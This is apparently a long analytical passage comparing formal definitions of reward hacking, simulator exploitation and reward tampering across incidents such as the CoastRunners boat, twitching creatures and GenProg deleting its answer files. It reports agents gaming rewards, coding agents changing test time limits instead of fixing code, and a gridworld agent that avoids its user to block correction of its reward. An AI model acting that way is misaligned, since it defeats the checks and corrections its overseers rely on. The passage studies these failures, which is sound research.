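### The boat race with different drivers

The boat race is hard to classify because the definition correlates the two rewards step by step. Suppose a competent driver takes 100 steps to complete the course, hitting a target on ten of them and crossing the finish line on another. If the true reward is one point for finishing, it is zero at every step where the game awards points, and the game awards nothing at the finish. With all steps weighted equally, the correlation is about −0.03. Under a literal reading of the definition, the game score therefore isn't a proxy for finishing, and the boat's behavior in the lagoon isn't reward hacking.

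This seems to be a fault in the translation, not the definition. One solution is to give the true reward for progress along the track. If the driver moves forward on 80 steps, hits targets on ten of those, and spends the other 20 steps stuck after a crash, the correlation between hitting targets and making progress is about 0.17. Circling makes no net progress, so it counts as hacking.

Another solution is to treat each run as a single choice, with the game score as the proxy reward and finishing as the true reward. In the earlier example, a run that finishes scores 10 points, idling scores 0, and circling scores 60 without finishing. Circling is the best policy under the proxy, but its true return is 0. Whether it counts as hacking depends on the reference policy it is compared with.

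| Reference policy | True return | Correlation | Is circling reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes nine runs in ten, otherwise idles | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Finishes one run in 1,000, otherwise idles | 0.001 | 1 | Yes |
| Never finishes | 0 | Undefined | No |
| Always finishes with the same score | 1 | Undefined | The definition doesn't apply |

Circling is clearly reward hacking when the reference policy is a competent driver, but not when it is a random policy that never finishes. The random policy's true reward never varies, so the formula for the correlation divides by zero. Circling also can't have a lower true return than the random policy, because both returns are 0. If the reference policy finishes even once in a thousand runs, circling counts as a hack again, though such a driver is hardly more competent.

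The correlation is again undefined for the perfect driver, whose runs are all alike, even though switching to circling lowers the true return from 1 to 0. The definition needs a reference policy whose runs vary enough to show that the two rewards are correlated. Real drivers make mistakes, so their runs vary and this problem is unlikely to matter much in practice, but it could affect someone who writes an entry as a small decision problem with a single "intended" policy.

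The table also shows that a high correlation can guarantee little. In the top two rows the correlation is perfect, and the penalty in the lower bound disappears. But the bound doesn't rule out circling in the lagoon, because it covers only policies that do only what the reference policy sometimes does, and neither driver ever circles there.

Human players are probably the best reference policy for this incident, since most people play to finish. OpenAI didn't report how often they finished, but the verdict would change only if they very rarely did.

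### Who chooses the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the choice of reference policy to whoever applies the definition. Their examples suggest that either the behavior the designer had in mind or the methods people already use would be a sensible source. These are often the same, but not always.

The summarization experiments by Ziegler and colleagues show how a reasonable choice of reference policy or true reward can change whether a model counts as reward hacking. They trained a language model on people's judgments of its news summaries. It learned to copy, taking 98 percent of its summary sentences straight from the articles. The table compares it with the model it started from and with another model that learned from human-written summaries. Possible true rewards include accuracy and ROUGE, which scores the phrases a summary shares with a reference text.

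| Model | Average ROUGE score | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 20.6 | 6 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 31.1 | 19 |
| Trained on human judgments | 28.7 | 29 |

If ROUGE is the true reward, the model trained on human judgments does better than the original model but worse than the one trained on human-written summaries. Assuming that the judgments correlate with ROUGE, it would count as reward hacking only when compared with the model trained on summaries. If accuracy is the true reward, it isn't reward hacking compared with either model. Ziegler and colleagues say their goal was to satisfy human judgment, not ROUGE, and this favors the conclusion that the model isn't reward hacking. But they also found that labelers seemed to check mainly for copied text, which is quick to verify, and not for everything the researchers meant by quality.

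The freedom to choose a reference policy adds to the problem of hindsight, because someone who already supplies the true reward after an incident can choose that policy too. It would help to name the reference policy before deciding whether the incident counts as reward hacking, and to report whether another plausible policy would reverse the result.

Agents trained from scratch may have no obvious reference policy. Many of the game-playing agents and evolved creatures on the master list probably started with random behavior. That starting point is easy to identify but sets a very low standard, as the boat race shows. A competent policy sets a better standard, but a designer who already had one might have less need to train an agent. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the reference policy for their gridworld on the true reward, which is possible only in an experiment.

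Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a method that is meant to work even with a poor reference policy. It trains an agent on the proxy, asks people to compare the agent's behavior with the reference policy's, and learns a correction to the proxy from their answers. When the proxy ranks two runs differently from a person, the method favors lowering the reward for the run the person judged worse, assuming the proxy had set it too high. They think that excessive rewards of this kind account for most of the examples that Krakovna and colleagues discuss. The agent doesn't have to stay near the reference policy, which serves only as a point of comparison.

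Another option is to compare an agent with its own earlier policy. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) say that a change of policy during training induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. This applies the ranking test's two inequalities only to the policies before and after an update. It needs no outside reference policy, so it suits agents trained from scratch. However, the verdict depends on the path training took. A boat that learned to finish the race and later switched to circling would count as hacking, while one that went straight from random driving to circling might not. OpenAI didn't say in its post which of these happened.

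The method predicts the result of training with and without each surprising new experience. It discards the experience if including it would lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Their method needs some initial experience without hacking, or the agent can't tell real progress from an exploit. In the robot tasks, random movements were enough, because they were unlikely to trigger the exploit. For the gridworlds, the researchers had to build safe versions with the exploit removed, so they had to know what it was.

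### Comparing with no agent at all

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy propose a comparison that requires fewer choices. Their baseline is the expected true return if nobody deploys an agent. An agent that does worse than this is harmful, in the sense that its designer would have been better off without it.

They argue that the reference policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition may be very good, so a policy can do worse than it and still be useful. They also argue that a single threshold can't distinguish a policy that falls just short from one that does terribly. Their objection to ranking definitions is that these don't measure harm at all.

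To measure degrees of harm, they add a second value. The orthogonal value is the expected true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, among those that are independent of the true reward. In the building game *Minecraft*, this might mean filling the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. Either would erase a city that a player had spent years building, though it would still be better than a city designed to horrify the player. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, between 0 and 1, if

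V ≤ η · V_orthogonal + (1 − η) · V_baseline.

In the worked gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved 3.9 would be catastrophic to degree one half, because it would undo half of the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value.

This test gives the opposite result for each of the two entries. Without an agent, nobody steers the boat and it doesn't finish, so the baseline value is 0 and circling does no harm. The orthogonal value is presumably also 0, which leaves no scale for measuring degrees. But the text generator did worse than producing no text, at least if somebody had to read its output. The definition doesn't require the reward to be a reasonable proxy, so the flipped sign makes no difference.

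I don't think this makes the baseline value a better test of specification gaming. Most entries on the master list describe games and simulations in which failure hurts nobody. They are interesting because of the gap between what the designer rewarded and what they wanted, and a reference policy captures that gap better. The baseline value is more useful for deciding how much a failure matters once an agent acts in the world.

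Marklund and colleagues' definition also requires someone to decide what would happen without the agent. In the glucose simulator, the patient might go back to an ordinary insulin controller, which is the reference policy that Laidlaw and colleagues used, or might have no automatic treatment, which would probably set a much lower standard. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and about the designer's own preferences, so it assesses a way of designing agents rather than a single recorded run.

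## Cases that depend on faults in the simulator

In many entries on the master list, the designer rewarded the right thing, but a fault in a physics engine or a game let the agent earn the reward in the wrong way. Skalse et al. and Laidlaw et al. both define reward hacking by comparing two rewards, so their definitions are hard to apply to incidents that may involve only one.

### How the faults work

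The "twitching" entry concerns simulated creatures that Karl Sims bred in 1994. Lehman and colleagues explain that the goal was to swim, and that the simulator calculated motion with the Euler method. This method advances time in short steps and treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each step, which adds a little energy to anything that moves back and forth. For a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

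1 + (hω)²,

where h is the length of a step and ω is how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. If hω is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, the energy grows by 1 percent at every step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough for ordinary swimming and still give free energy to a creature that rapidly twitches small body parts.

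*Specification Gaming Examples* has several similar entries. A walking creature in the physics engine Box2D clipped one leg into the other, and the resulting phantom forces slid it along the ground. Other creatures sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator could detect a collision, and gained energy when the floor pushed them back out. An evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that they caused an overflow error, so the simulator estimated them as zero and the program got a perfect score. Overflow happens when a number is too big for the space that holds it. For example, a 16-bit counter goes up to 65,535 and records 65,536 as zero.

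Some software faults are easy to fit to the definitions because the reward and the designer's goal already differ inside the simulator. In one entry, a creature that had to stick to the ceiling was scored on its average height, and it found a physics bug that let it snap out of bounds. Height is the proxy and contact with the ceiling is a natural true reward, so the definitions can be applied without considering what real physics would do. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in *Minecraft*. An agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed its inventory before the game had filled the crafting grid. The item then appeared in the inventory, which earned the reward, but the agent could not use it.

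Whether the two rewards differ in the aircraft entry depends on what the overflow affected. If it affected only the number used in the score, the score left out a large force on the simulated aircraft, and the two rewards differ. If it also affected the simulated motion, the landing was gentle by the simulator's rules.

### Why the definitions find no hack

Twitching is harder to classify because the creature does travel a long way in the simulator. Suppose the designer both wants and rewards distance. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column shows a possible repair.

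| Behavior | Meters in the simulator | Meters in reality | Simulator distance, minus 20 for twitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Twitch | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounce off the floor | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Skalse and colleagues evaluate the proxy and the true reward in one fixed environment, which here is the simulator. Both are distance, so they give each policy the same return and can't rank any two policies in opposite orders. Twitching therefore doesn't count as reward hacking under their definition. It doesn't count under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues either, with ordinary walkers as the reference policy, because the rewards are perfectly correlated and twitching has a true return of 20, four times what the walkers achieve.

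### Penalizing the exploit

One repair, which leaves both published definitions unchanged, is to assign the exploit a low true reward, as in the last column of the table. Switching from walking to twitching then raises the proxy return from 5 to 20 and lowers the true return from 5 to 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Twitching also counts as reward hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, because the two rewards agree on everything the walkers do and the twitching creature earns a lower true return than they do.

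*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this kind of repair is always available. Whenever a simulator and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, there is a second reward that, inside the simulator, ranks them the way reality does. The proof constructs it by subtracting one policy's visit counts from the other's:

R′ = F(walk) − F(twitch).

R′ gives 10 points for each walking step and −10 for each twitch. Over a ten-step run, a creature that only walks gets a return of 100, and one that only twitches gets −100.

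However, R′ has nothing to do with distance, and a creature that walked in circles would also receive a return of 100. The same subtraction works for any two policies with different visit counts, whether or not a simulator was at fault. The proof shows that the two problems are mathematically related, but a tester who used R′ would be assuming what the test is meant to determine.

The penalty for twitching is less artificial but still covers only an exploit that somebody has noticed. A creature that bounces off the floor keeps its full 15 meters. A better penalty would subtract any distance the creature traveled using energy its muscles did not supply. This would cover twitching, bouncing and perhaps the hooked legs, and a designer could have written it before seeing any of them.

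### Scoring one reward in two environments

Another repair keeps distance as the only reward and evaluates it twice, once in the simulator and once in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this idea into a definition of model exploitation. Two sets of transition probabilities, T and T′, are exploitable relative to a reward and a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

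J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

This definition applies the ranking test to two environments instead of two rewards. In the simulator, twitching scores 20 and walking scores 5, but in reality twitching scores 0 and walking scores 5, so the simulator is exploitable. The definition also covers bouncing off the floor, without anyone having to think of a penalty for it. The paper's definition is the first, to its authors' knowledge, to base the safety of a world model on whether it preserves the ranking of policies. Earlier work mostly measured how far a model's predictions or values were from the true ones.

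For evolved creatures, this comparison also fits the older definitions if each creature counts as a single choice. Its simulated distance is then the proxy reward for that choice, and its real distance is the true reward. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require becomes useful because it measures how well simulated distance predicts real distance among ordinary creatures. The drawback, as in the mushroom experiment, is that a fault in the environment looks like a badly chosen reward.

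The shortcut doesn't work if it is applied step by step, keeping the simulator's states and rewarding each action with the distance it would cover under real physics. A twitching creature stores the energy it gains from the simulator's fault as speed. A creature already moving at an impossible speed would keep moving for a while under real physics too, so this reward would credit it with much of the distance.

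The comparison also requires a second environment, at least in principle. Nobody physically built Sims's creatures, so "reality" for them means a more accurate simulation. Games are harder to handle. One entry describes an agent that slipped through the walls of a level in *Sonic*, where the bug is in the released game. The comparison would need a patched version, and whoever wrote the patch would have to decide what counted as a bug. In *Qbert*, where a bug gave an agent nearly a million points, people also disagree about whether to call the exploit reward tampering.

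Finding exploitability on a large set of policies is as uninformative as finding hackability, because any two environments are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Since every simulator is slightly wrong, nearly every simulator is exploitable on such a set. Short lists of policies are more informative, as they were for rewards, but they lack the guarantee that Skalse and colleagues proved for finite sets. For some tasks and lists, no two environments can give conflicting rankings, because the reward depends on the agent's actions and hardly at all on their consequences. For others, the paper leaves open when a useful unexploitable pair of environments exists.

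### A limit on how far ahead to plan

The weaker definition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which counts a pair of policies only if each environment prefers its favorite by more than ε, comes with a guarantee. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ measures the simulator's worst error. It is the largest difference, across all states and actions, between the two environments' probabilities for the next state, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A more accurate simulator allows a longer horizon, which matches the common view that errors build up over time.

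For a physics engine, this result offers much less protection than the formula suggests. An Euler simulation is deterministic, so it predicts one next state from any given state. If that state is wrong by a millimeter, it doesn't overlap with the right one, and δ is 1 unless the states are coarse enough to hide the error. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps in this example. The measure gives the same value to a rounding error and a creature flying through the floor. A measure based on the distance between states might be more useful for the entries on the master list.

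### Treating the fault as a false assumption

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so they need no second reward or second environment. They say the designers of the leg-hooking robot misspecified its task by making incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. They call the problem "a failure of abstraction", because any specification leaves out details of the world, and an agent may find one that matters. They add that designers usually don't make such assumptions explicitly, because the details never occur to them.

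In the example, the designer assumed that a creature could move only by something like walking or swimming. Twitching satisfies the literal specification, which is to go far in this simulator, but doesn't achieve the intended outcome. The same reasoning covers the aircraft, *Sonic* and the creature on the ceiling, so it probably comes closest to how Krakovna chose the entries. It doesn't conflict with the formal definitions, but only because it doesn't use them. The verdict doesn't depend on the distances of 20 and 0 meters, and two people who disagree about an entry can't settle the disagreement by calculation.

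It is also too broad, because designers sometimes make false assumptions that turn out well. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers looked for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move. They removed the rule that ended a run when the robot's torso dropped too low. They had assumed the robot could not move without its feet touching the ground, but it fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, with almost no foot contact. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to bugs in the physics engine, in which case a real robot might not be able to do the same. But if it could, the researchers' assumption would still have been false, and there would be no exploit under the two-environment definition.

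Dharna and colleagues distinguish exploits of a proxy from exploits of an environment, but a case from *StarCraft II* shows how small the difference can be. Researchers were training agents to control individual units in small battles, and the rewards were rising as they had hoped. But the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI then took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary rules to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues say the case would have counted as hacking the reward if the researchers had penalized the agents instead.

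The agents' behavior would have been the same whichever fix the researchers chose, so the choice of fix is a poor basis for classifying it. That basis also gives no clear answer when researchers apply both fixes. For example, in an early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the playing area and also added a penalty for leaving it.

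The two-environment definition is the best of the three repairs when an accurate second environment is available, because it can reveal exploits that nobody has noticed. For a game without one, a penalty based on a general rule is more practical. The idea of a false assumption is most useful for deciding what to include in the second environment or the penalty.

### Exploiting a learned model

Some agents train inside a neural network that predicts what an environment will do. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained such a network on the shooting game *Doom*, then trained a small controller entirely inside its predictions. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting fireballs, or that extinguished the fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. According to Ha and Schmidhuber, the controller also had access to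 the network's internal state, the equivalent of the game engine's memory.

This is the same problem as twitching, with the network in place of the physics engine. The designers wanted a high score and rewarded a high score, so there is only one reward but two environments, the network and the game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), compares scores in the two environments, which most entries do not. In one setting, controllers usually got a perfect score of 2,100 inside the network but did worse than a random policy in the actual game.

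This apparent reversal may not meet the definition. In that setting, the network could not produce futures in which monsters shoot. If no monster ever fires, a random policy might also score 2,100, and then the network would rank the two policies equally. A model that gives every policy the same score can never reverse a preference, so it counts as unexploitable even though it is useless for training. The controller that extinguished fireballs is a better example of exploitation, because it had to behave in a particular way to benefit from the network's errors.

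The list's "Model-based planner" entry describes the same weakness in agents that use a learned model to compare possible plans. Suppose every plan would really earn 10 points, and the model's predictions are off by at most 2 points in familiar situations and by up to 30 in unfamiliar ones. With enough plans, the one with the highest prediction will almost certainly pass through an unfamiliar situation. Choosing the highest prediction favors plans that the model overrates, even if the planner isn't searching for errors.

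### Why staying close to ordinary behavior gives no guarantee

*World Models* attributes the failure to states far from the network's training data. The policy that collected the data acts much like a reference policy, and the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues becomes uninformative for the same states. If ordinary walkers never twitch, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, as it was for cars that never blocked the ramp, and the bound provides no guarantee for a twitching creature.

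The penalty is still large when the walkers twitch only rarely. If they twitch once in 10,000 steps and the new creature only twitches, the divergence is 9,999. With a correlation of 0.9, the penalty is about 44 standard deviations.

A better formula couldn't solve the problem when the walkers never twitch. They would have the same experiences in two worlds that differ only in whether twitching moves a creature, so no statistic based on their behavior can show which world they are in.

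A penalty for leaving familiar territory can still prevent the exploit, since an agent that maximizes the bound will not twitch. But the agent also will not try a new gait, which defeats the purpose of many evolutionary experiments. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes other defenses with a similar trade-off. MOReL, a method from 2020, alters the learned model so that an agent gets stuck when it enters a region where predictions are uncertain. In robust decision processes, the agent plans for the worst environment in a set.

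Roboticists, who call the problem the sim-to-real gap, often vary the simulator's physics during training so that an agent can't depend on one version. This helps only if the changes affect the fault. Changing the friction or the weight of a creature's limbs wouldn't replace the Euler method, so twitching might still work in every version.

### Whether these cases matter outside simulators

Krakovna and colleagues argue that failures of abstraction also occur in the real world, anticipating the objection that such incidents are amusing but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable agent might find one.

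One entry involves no simulator. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to configure a physical circuit as an oscillator, which should generate its own steady signal. Dharna and colleagues recount that the best circuit scored almost perfectly but was acting as a radio. It amplified signals from nearby computers, which looked stable during the two milliseconds in which the researchers sampled them. The researchers had wrongly treated the circuit as isolated from the room.

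The comparison with traffic is weaker in one respect, because twitching works only in the simulator. If an engineer built the creature, it would shake and go nowhere. This probably wouldn't be dangerous, and a single test would reveal it. An agent that exploited a flaw in real routing software would succeed outside the simulator too. Better physics would not expose the problem, and deciding whether the agent had done harm would require a true reward that covered the effects on drivers.

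Software agents fall somewhere in between. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets on reward hacking by language models and includes "environment exploitation" as one of six categories. In its example, an agent whose tests had timed out changed the time limit or the state of the test runner instead of fixing the code. If the reward is for finishing within the original limit, the agent passes in the altered test environment and fails in ordinary use, much like the twitching creature. Unlike the creature, which exploited an existing fault, the agent altered its environment.

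Quan and colleagues also asked language models to identify reward hacking in records of agents' actions. Five models correctly classified between 54 and 79 percent of the examples of environment exploitation. Four of them scored at least 98 percent on cases in which an agent had rewritten the code that computed its reward. There were at most 43 examples of environment exploitation, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap for those four models is large. This may be because a rewritten grading function is suspicious in itself, whereas a model has to know what a time limit was for to see why changing it is suspicious.

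## Cases in which the agent interferes with its reward

An agent that rewrites its own grading code can earn a high reward even if the designer chose the right reward and simulated the environment accurately. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means that an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward. In such a case, comparing two rewards or two environments can show that something went wrong, but not that the agent interfered.

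### Corrupted rewards

In the 2017 model that Everitt and colleagues applied to the boat race, the agent receives its reward through an unreliable channel. The model adds a corruption function C to an ordinary Markov decision process. C takes the present state s and the true reward there, and returns the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, when the robot is in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged elsewhere. The same form covers an agent that hijacks its reward channel, and the boat, for which C raises the reward in the lagoon.

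The model therefore puts tampering, sensor faults and badly chosen rewards into a single category. Everitt and colleagues note that they could also have defined the model with a true reward function and an observed one. Every problem in this category can be described by these two reward functions, so the ranking test from Skalse and colleagues applies directly.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" also proves an impossibility result about regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function can occur together with any corruption function, then the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

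The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead. The corruption function differs too, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. For example, suppose the house robot observes a reward of 1 both for standing in the shower and for baking cakes. In one world, baking is really worth 1 and showering 0, and in the mirror image these values are swapped. The robot can't tell the worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for k steps out of ten and showers for the rest, its true return is k in one world and 10 − k in the other. The best policy earns 10 in either world, so the robot's regret is 10 − k or k. One of these is always at least 5, which is half the worst policy's regret of 10.

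Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, because the observed reward gives no information about the true reward if any corruption is possible. Anyone classifying incidents is in much the same position as the robot. No amount of data about the boat's score could establish that the designers cared about finishing, so that information has to come from another source.

The positive results depend on assuming that some states are safe and that only a limited number of the others have corrupt rewards. Even then, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to allow for corruption can have nearly the maximum regret. Richer data, such as a supervisor's separate assessments of some states, can sometimes solve the problem completely when the errors come from a sensor.

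### Implemented and intended rewards

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a narrower account, first published in 2019, which covers only agents that influence their own reward process. This process includes the program or learned model that computes the reward, the mechanism that supplies its input, and sometimes a way for the user to update it.

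They give the reward function R a parameter Θ, which determines how it scores each state. The intended parameter is Θ*, and the implemented one at time t is Θ_t. In state S_t,

observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t) and intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*).

The implemented parameter can change from one step to the next, either because the user corrects it or because the agent interferes with it. A difference between Θ_t and Θ* does not by itself show tampering, since the user may not have corrected the function yet.

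The account identifies interference using "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function), under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. They usually require the agent to leave the source code alone and not interfere with the feedback that trains the function. In the formal model, they are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

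A bug in some versions of a *Super Mario* game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. In a hypothetical example, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

An agent can also falsify the information its reward function receives without changing the function, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and uses it to appear to be at its destination. Another parameter describes how the features that matter for the task appear in the function's input. Some variation in this relationship is acceptable, since a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. Tampering occurs when the agent moves the relationship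 outside its intended range.

The boat's circling is neither kind of tampering, because the scoring rule was unchanged and the game correctly recorded which targets the boat hit. The paper is less clear about how tampering relates to gaming. Its introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering, but a later passage describes input tampering as a form of gaming.

Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward function tampering in an ordinary Markov decision process. A tester also has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the user was assuming. Identifying tampering therefore depends on more guesses about intent than identifying hackability does.

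### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent would benefit from tampering. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first can directly affect the second. A dotted arrow from a node to a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, because each time step has its own nodes.

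A very simple diagram of tampering has four nodes and two routes from the action to the reward:

- action → state → reward
- action → reward parameter → reward

The user wants the agent to earn its reward by changing the state, for instance by delivering something. The agent has an opportunity to tamper because it can also influence its reward through the reward parameter.

In this account, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be such a goal only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If no such path goes through the reward parameter, the agent can't gain by influencing it. This holds for any probabilities, reward values and level of agent ability, as long as the diagram is correct.

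A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable can affect another. For example, if the implemented function already gives every state the maximum reward, the agent has nothing to gain from changing the parameter, even though the path through it is still in the diagram.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise for diagrams with a single decision. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that structure has it. The paper proves that its criterion for this is complete, meaning that whenever the right kind of path exists, some model has the incentive. Whether a particular incident fits such a model depends on the incident's numerical details.

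The definition of the incentive has changed since the first papers on these diagrams. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted an incentive wherever an agent could earn more if it were able to set the variable directly. By that standard, almost any agent has an incentive to control its reward function, even if none of its actions could affect that function. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticized the definition for including events that the agent can't bring about. Requiring the path to start at the agent's decision excludes them. The narrower definition suits the recorded incidents better, because they depend on what a system was able to do.

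### Rocks and diamonds

The main example of reward function tampering is a small gridworld with a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves objects by pushing them. Its observed reward at each step is

Θ_diamond · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock · (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended reward parameters are 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented parameters start with the signs reversed. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user corrects both. The grid also has a special tile for each parameter, and stepping on it switches that parameter between 1 and −1. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't step on the special tiles.

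The table shows the outcome for three kinds of agent, assuming the goal area has room for all three objects. The paper describes the behavior, and the reward values follow from the formula.

| Agent | Final values (diamond, rock) | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for changes to it | −1, 1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
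| Uses its current reward function and ignores changes to it | 1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent maximizes the reward it will observe, so it sets both parameters to 1 and then collects everything. *Agent Incentives* bases its definition on a kind of calculation that changes one variable as the agent's action would change it and holds the others fixed. We can use this kind of calculation to check that the agent gains from the tampering itself. Suppose all three objects are in the goal area and the parameters have their starting values. The observed reward is 2 − 1 = 1. If the agent had stepped on the diamond tile but the objects were the same, the reward would be 3. The gain of 2 comes entirely through the reward parameter, so in this model the agent has an incentive to tamper with it.

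The earlier definitions also apply here, as long as the state includes the two parameters. If the agent switches from visiting the user and then collecting only the diamond to tampering, the observed reward rises from 1 to 3 and the intended reward falls from 1 to −1, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the reference policy is to visit the user and collect the diamond, the behavior also counts as reward hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. But neither definition distinguishes this case from that of the boat, which did not tamper with anything.

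The other two agents in the table use an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent predicts the states a plan would lead to and scores them with its current reward function. Switching a parameter no longer improves the score, because the agent judges the result by the old value. However, its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, and the designer must decide whether the agent should take this into account.

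An agent that does so foresees that visiting the user would make it collect the diamond, which its current function penalizes. It therefore avoids the user, stays off the special tiles and gathers rocks. This is the worst result in the table by the intended reward. Everitt and colleagues count preventing an update as tampering, even though the agent has changed nothing, and walking around the user breaks one of the intended-RF conditions.

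They argue that preserving the reward function is the only instrumental goal that such an agent can have for it, under three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, so it does not directly affect the rest of the environment.
- It contains no information about how the environment will change.
- The reward for a step depends only on the state at that step, not on which reward function the agent has by then.

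These assumptions can fail in realistic cases. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent might also change its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function plans as if it would always have the present one. It has no instrumental goal to influence the function if the function is private and the reward depends only on the state. This result doesn't require the assumption about information, because the agent plans as if it would never observe the later reward functions. In the gridworld, it collects the diamond without avoiding the user or stepping on the special tiles.

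That good result presumably depends on where the user is standing. The agent starts out pursuing rocks and gets corrected because the user is on its way. If the user stood in a far corner, an agent indifferent to correction would have no reason to go there. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats the user's updates as evidence about the intended reward. If it knows the updates are trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible. But an agent seeking information might get it in undesirable ways, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

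### Fake diamonds

A second gridworld illustrates tampering with inputs. The agent and the reward function see only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear to be in the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

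Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't help, because the function never changes and would give the fake diamonds full credit. The reward could instead depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed sequence of choices reliably completes the task, rewarding only that sequence would prevent this kind of tampering. But as Everitt and colleagues admit, a designer who knew the sequence could simply program the agent to follow it.

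Another option is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its camera image. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens may still have an accurate internal record of where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's internal states correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be able to game the reward by entering states that the function misinterprets.

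### Classifying the entries

The clearest case of tampering on the master list is GenProg, the program-repair system that deleted the files containing the correct answers. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the program it was repairing then printed nothing. The stored answers act as the reward parameter because they determine which outputs score well. Deleting them violated an obvious intended-RF condition, that the answers stay in place. This is better described as reward function tampering, even though the answers could be seen as an input to the comparison program, because they set the standard for a repair and contain no information about how a candidate behaved.

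GenProg did not plan the deletion, but the definition still applies because it requires only that the system influence the reward function and break a condition.

If GenProg had scored every candidate against a protected copy of the original answers, printing nothing would have earned no credit. Protecting the scoring rule wouldn't have helped in the CoastRunners boat race, because the boat would have earned just as many points. Scoring the outcome with the original reward function is therefore a useful check for reward function tampering, and it doesn't require a true reward.

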